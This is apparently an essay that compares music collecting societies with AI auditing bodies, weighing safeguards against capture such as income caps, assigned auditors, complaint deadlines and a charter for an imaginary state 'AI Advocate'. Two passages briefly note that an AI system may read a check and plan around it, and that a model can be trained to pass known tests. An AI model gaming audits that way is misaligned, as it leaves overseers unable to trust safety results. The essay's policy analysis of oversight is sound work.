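Collecting societies and AI bodies share the conditions that make capture likely. The people they serve are scattered, and most have little at stake individually. A songwriter in Lyon can't count how often a café in Leeds plays her songs, and a loan applicant can't watch an auditor test a lending model. Both kinds of body may also get much of their money from a few large payers.

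However, safety cannot be counted the way royalties can. If a society misses a tenth of a song's plays, a recount in any year will reveal the shortfall. Suppose a strict auditor approves only AI systems with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a serious accident, while a lenient one accepts 1%, and each approves ten systems. The chance of seeing no serious accidents in five years is 95% for the strict auditor and 61% for the lenient one, so a regulator that waits for accidents will often be unable to tell them apart. It would learn more by repeating some of the auditors' work, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Checks on AI also need to come earlier, because some accidents cannot be undone, whereas a society can pay a late royalty with interest.

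Competition causes the opposite problem in auditing, because a developer can easily replace its auditor, while members find it hard to leave a society. Copying the 2014 directive's right to withdraw into an audit law would therefore strengthen the developer instead of the public. A public-interest representative is more like a society because the public will usually have only one. Regular reviews and a right of challenge matter more in that case.

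A society also knows who its members are, so it can send them accounts and invite them to vote, but nobody has a complete list of the people AI systems affect. The general meeting therefore has no direct equivalent, and courts, regulators or randomly chosen citizens have to take its place. The closest comparison is the MLC, which collects money for songwriters who have never heard of it.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare AI governance with fifty older practices, from football refereeing to bank supervision. They point out another difference: an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it. An auditor may therefore have to keep some tests secret, which limits how open it can be. Rosenbacke and colleagues present their comparisons as illustrations, not as proof that a rule from another field will work for AI. The same caution applies to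 rules borrowed from collecting societies.

### What the failures look like in AI

The nearest equivalent of an unmatched royalty is a complaint or finding that nobody follows up. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised traffic that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a developer carries from one model into the next.

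Ignored complaints are only partly like unmatched royalties. Somebody eventually receives leftover royalties, while nobody directly receives money when a complaint is ignored, though the developer saves the cost of a repair and the auditor avoids a quarrel with its client. Many complaints are also mistaken, whereas every unmatched royalty belongs to someone, so a backlog of 10,000 complaints is weaker evidence of failure than $10 million in unmatched royalties.

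An auditor that doesn't disclose what it chose to audit is like a collecting society that doesn't disclose how it distributes royalties. If an auditor has 1,000 hours and spends 900 of them on biological weapons, only 100 are left for everything else, including how a chatbot treats teenagers. People who read only that the system passed will not know this. Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. But full disclosure is riskier for an auditor than for a collecting society, because a developer that knows the tests in advance can train its model to pass them. The auditor could announce the subjects before the audit and describe the tests afterwards.

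The analogy between collecting societies and AI bodies is weakest when it compares large members to dominant funders. A publisher with a large catalogue wants its society to collect more money and spend less, which also helps small members. This shared interest is the best argument for giving large members extra votes, but it doesn't justify giving developers influence over their auditors. A developer that provides most of an auditor's income benefits from a cheap and favourable audit. It may want a strict audit if its customers demand proof of safety, but it still gains from leniency on faults that customers can't see.

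### Nine safeguards

The table sets out nine rules that collecting societies, courts or regulators have tried, or that critics have proposed.

| Rule | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on income from one source | Dependence on one funder | Indirect, from credit ratings | Fewer auditors qualify | Pay through affiliates or in kind |
| A third party assigns the auditor | Developer picks a lenient auditor | Strong, though Gujarat changed several things at once | Higher fees, less specialised auditors | Limit the auditor's access |
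| Reports in a fixed format | Hidden choices about what to check | Moderate: EU societies' varied reports were hard to compare | Staff time | Vague answers under every heading |
| Deadlines for acting on complaints | Complaints that nobody follows up | Mixed: many EU societies paid late despite deadlines | Investigators | Close cases without investigating |
| No benefit to insiders from unresolved cases | Reluctance to look | Mostly theoretical: the MLC has been patient so far | Delays over false alarms | Call serious findings minor |
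| Limits on weighted votes | Control by large members | Moderate, from cases such as SGAE | Large members may leave | Vote through subsidiaries |
| Fixed term with open review | Nobody re-examines a failing body | Weak: one completed MLC review | Time and uncertainty | Automatic renewal |
| Right of challenge for outsiders | Body and company agree at the public's expense | Fairly strong, from utility advocates | Delay and weak claims | Withhold information |
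| Outside audit of the body | False reports and capture by staff | Fairly strong, from Gujarat and AEPI | Repeating some of the work | Choose a friendly examiner |

### The price of independence

A cap on the share of income an auditor may earn from any one developer can create a monopoly. Suppose six developers of equal size each hire one auditor, and the cap is 20%. Every auditor then needs at least five clients, so the six developers can support only one auditor. A 50% cap would leave room for three. Auditors with other sources of income could meet the cap more easily, but the market for assessing the largest developers may be too small for a strict cap.

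A large accounting firm could meet almost any cap on the share of its income from one source and still not be independent. Arthur Andersen had thousands of clients besides Enron, but the partners who handled Enron's account depended on it far more than the firm as a whole did. A useful cap would therefore apply to the team handling the account as well as the firm. It would also treat a developer and its affiliates as one source and count free computing credits as income.

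Assigning auditors is better supported by evidence but may make audits more expensive. The researchers in Gujarat paid auditors 88% more than the plants had. With the same increase, a $4 million AI audit would cost $7.5 million, though the old fee in Gujarat was unusually low. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Standard terms would cost less than assignment and stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with better terms, but the developer could still reward that auditor with more work.

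Vote limits apply only to bodies whose members or funders vote, so they are irrelevant to most auditors. They matter more for standards committees and representatives. Giving each corporate group one vote would stop a multinational from gaining extra influence through its national branches, as reportedly happens in the EU's AI standards committee. But if funding is voluntary, a company that loses votes may stop paying.

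### Reports and complaints

A fixed report format costs little, but it must require the right information. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, since an AI system can change within days of an audit. Illinois specifies much of the content of its compulsory audits. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, each report must describe the methods and any material departures from the law, and the lead auditor must sign it. Outsiders would benefit more if Illinois also fixed the format of the public summary.

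Headings alone won't prevent vague answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a laboratory that describes its safety controls to name a person and give a date and a number. It would also have to describe a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has used or tested one. "We have robust procedures for pausing a release" would fail this test. A laboratory could pass by naming the executive who can stop a release and giving the date she received that power and the number of times she has used it. The test cannot show whether she used the power wisely.

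A body needs enough staff to meet its deadlines for complaints. Suppose it receives 5,000 complaints a year and spends an hour sorting each one, and 5% need another 40 hours of investigation. That is 15,000 hours of work, or about nine full-time staff, who would cost roughly $1.4 million a year at $150,000 each. A body without that money can still meet a 90-day deadline by rejecting every complaint without investigating it. Any body with a deadline should therefore publish how many complaints led to a change, and an outsider should re-examine a sample of the rest.

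It is harder to stop people from benefiting while a case stays open. Suppose a finding takes six weeks to investigate, and each week's delay to a release costs the developer $2 million. If the developer can release the system during the investigation, it avoids $12 million in delay costs. A rule that blocks the release until the investigation ends removes this benefit, but it costs the developer $12 million even when the finding is a false alarm. If a real fault would cause $100 million of damage and the investigation would prevent it, the rule is worthwhile when more than 12% of findings are real.

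Under such a rule, the developer would want to classify as many findings as possible as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require it to record who made that decision and who objected beforehand, and to publish in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next important step. If money is left over from an unresolved case, the simplest solution is to send it to the public treasury, as most court orders in the FTC's refund programmes do.

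### Reviews and challenges from outside

The MLC's first periodic review took 29 months, almost half of its five-year cycle. That would be far too slow for an auditor of AI systems that change every few months. But more frequent reviews would give the auditor a stronger reason to please the official who decides whether to renew its designation.

Outsiders can find faults that insiders have missed. The Assembly committee's analysis recounts that in 2020 users noticed Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black faces, and that the company later confirmed it. The users needed no legal right, because anyone could upload a picture and see the result. A rejected loan applicant sees only one decision, so a right to challenge a lending model is of little use without access to records of other decisions. The right should also require the backing of, say, 50 affected people or one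 established non-profit, to discourage frivolous cases without requiring a mass campaign.

Brundage and colleagues propose an outside non-profit to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. But a supervisor might not use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and it used many of its powers but never the strongest. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, and someone else to review those decisions. They accept that this chain of checks has no natural end.

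### The body proposed in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each leading AI laboratory, with the power to stop actions such as starting a very large training run or letting autonomous agents operate outside a secure test environment. The participating laboratories would fund these supervisors through a shared pool. The paper argues that bank supervision works because banks do not control their supervisors' pay and supervisors can move from questions to warnings to orders.

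A separate body would judge what the laboratories and their investors say about who controls their systems. It would have five to seven members, including people from AI safety research, law or supervision, and institutional investment. No laboratory or fund being judged could have a seat. The body would publish each answer and say whether it met the four requirements, but it would not inspect models or certify their safety.

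The paper's test of independence is who can remove a member and who pays them. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. The pool would pay them, and no contributor could provide more than 20% of its money. A California IVO is less independent by this test because the developer pays it and can replace it after a year. The state can also end its designation.

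| Safeguard | California IVO | Proposed independent body |
|---|---|---|
| Income cap | No | Yes, 20% |
| Assignment by a third party | No, the developer chooses | Partly: laboratories cannot choose their judges, but the plan does not say who does |
| Fixed report format | Partly: methods and funding changes, but no results | Yes |
| Complaint deadlines | No | Partly: deadlines for judgements, but no complaints procedure |
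| No benefit from unresolved cases | No | Mostly: it names organisations that fail to answer |
| Limits on weighted votes | Not applicable | Yes: no seats for those under judgement |
| Fixed term and open review | No | Partly: fixed terms, but no outside review |
| Right of challenge | Partly: people can report misconduct from 2029 | No, though the organisation under judgement can reply |
| Outside audit | No regular audit | No: it reports on itself |

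### How California could fill the gaps

The IVO has only two partial passes, but California has at least made later checks possible. AB 1405 (final text on CalMatters) requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind an audit for ten years. The agency must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. A second team could therefore re-examine an old audit if someone gave it access and paid for the work.

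These rules apply to audits of the controls that a system needs to comply with state law, but SB 813 does not require an IVO to carry out such audits. A broader assessment of a model's risks might therefore fall outside the rules on reports and record-keeping.

The Government Operations Agency could fix some of this without a new law. The final text of SB 813, on GovBuddy, lists the minimum that the agency must consider when it writes the criteria for IVOs, so the agency could probably also cap their income from any one developer or require them to publish how many systems they assessed and how many did badly. Making developers accept an assigned auditor would almost certainly need legislation, because SB 813 does not even require them to hire one.

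OpenAI supported both California laws and the Business Software Alliance opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI's support is poor evidence that the laws are weak. A developer has little to fear from voluntary audits, but OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

The cost of the register could affect competition. The agency estimated that a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the state Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis. The enacted version may cost more or less, and the agency can charge auditors for the reasonable cost of running the register. If fees covered the full estimate, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. A high fee would hurt small non-profits most, and they may be the auditors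 least dependent on developers.

### Weak points in the independent body

The proposed body's design looks stronger, but nobody has set it up or tested it. Its independence test doesn't cover who appoints the members. If members choose their own successors, the body could become the kind of closed leadership that Michels described. If the laboratories choose the first members, the ban on seats for laboratories loses much of its value.

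The rule on removal also protects a captured majority. In a body of five, three members who agree can remove a fourth, because removal takes a majority of the other four, and they can then remove the fifth. A laboratory that wins over three members could end up with no opponents on the body. Only a court or an outside panel should be able to remove a member, and only for misconduct.

Under the 20% cap, contributors who share an interest could still provide all the money. Three laboratories could each pay 20%, and two investment funds that own shares in them could each pay another 20%. All five would be within the cap, and all would gain when the laboratories do well. A levy on parties with different interests, such as insurers and companies that buy AI systems, would reduce this problem.

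The body would also dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund had taken part. This would stop a useless organisation from continuing, but it gives members a reason to be lenient with the first one to volunteer. Members could avoid this problem by judging what laboratories have already published, whether or not the laboratories cooperate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that a laboratory could withdraw from the supervision contract when a stop would be expensive, so they think durable supervision will need a law. They disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, which is a reason for independent tests of the proposal, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

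### A charter for a public-interest representative

The following charter is for an imaginary state office, the AI Advocate, with a budget of $6 million a year:

1. The Advocate represents people affected by AI before regulators, standards bodies and courts. Each year it publishes the specific outcomes it will seek.
2. A compulsory levy on AI developers funds the office. The legislature sets the levy for six years at a time, and the Advocate accepts nothing else from developers.
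3. The legislature, the state's senior judges and a citizens' panel chosen by lot each appoint three of the nine board members. Members serve a single six-year term, and only a court can remove them, for misconduct.
4. The Advocate can see every document the regulator holds and can appeal against the regulator's decisions.
5. The Advocate answers complaints within 90 days and publishes how many led to a change.
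6. A simple majority of the board can start or drop a case.
7. If the Advocate declines or drops a case, 50 affected people or an established non-profit can take it over.
8. Board members and staff cannot work for a developer until 12 months after they leave.
9. Each year the state auditor picks three cases at random. A citizens' panel hears the evidence and says whether it would have taken the same position.
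10. The office closes after six years unless the legislature renews it after an open review.

### Trying to capture the Advocate

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million if the Advocate dropped a case. The developer cannot cut the Advocate's budget or hire another advocate, so it hints to the Advocate's chief lawyer, who earns $150,000, that a job at $500,000 will be available in 13 months. The job would pay the lawyer an extra $1.75 million over five years, and article 8 only delays it. Article 7 makes the offer less useful to the developer, because someone else can take over the case. But that person also needs the evidence, so the charter should give anyone who takes over a case the same right to see documents, under a duty of confidentiality.

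The developer could also hand over 200,000 pages of documents shortly before a hearing. At 50 pages an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours, or two and a half years of work, to read them. Software could speed this up but might miss something important. The regulator should be able to demand an accurate index and to postpone the hearing if the documents arrive late.

If both attempts fail, the developer can lobby against renewal. Article 10 protects the public from an Advocate that does nothing, but it also gives opponents of an effective Advocate a fixed date to campaign around. A longer term would reduce that risk but leave a bad Advocate in place for longer. One compromise is to let the office continue for another year on the same budget if the legislature fails to vote, so that legislators would have to vote publicly to close it.

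Large funders would find it harder to capture the Advocate, because developers have to pay the levy and get no votes in return. They would probably target the people who appoint the board. Suppose a developer can rely on the three board members appointed by the legislature, and each of the other six has an independent 20% chance of agreeing with it. The developer then has a 34% chance of getting the five votes needed to drop a case. If dropping a case took six votes, that chance would fall to 10%. Article 6 should therefore require six votes to drop a case but only five to start one. The drawback is that the Advocate will sometimes persist with a weak case.

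Other organised groups could also try to steer the Advocate. A profession that fears competition from AI might submit thousands of complaints and ask the office to oppose a medical system that would help patients. Even sincere complaints could lead the Advocate away from the wider public's interests. The citizens' panel is the best check on this, because people chosen by lot are unlikely to belong to the profession.

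Staff can capture the body most easily, since they decide what the board sees. Suppose they bury ten of a year's 100 cases because the work is dull or would upset a regulator they like. A random sample of three cases has only a 27% chance of including one of the ten. If the state auditor examined 20 cases instead, the chance would rise to 90%, though the auditor would still have to recognise that the case had been buried. Complaints should also go first to a register that staff cannot edit, or the buried cases will never be in the sample.

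The auditor could examine all 20 cases and send three to the panel. If each examination takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, all 20 would cost $80,000. With allowances of $300,000 for the panel, $70,000 for a financial audit and $100,000 a year towards the review held every six years, the checks would cost $550,000 a year in total, about 9% of the Advocate's budget.
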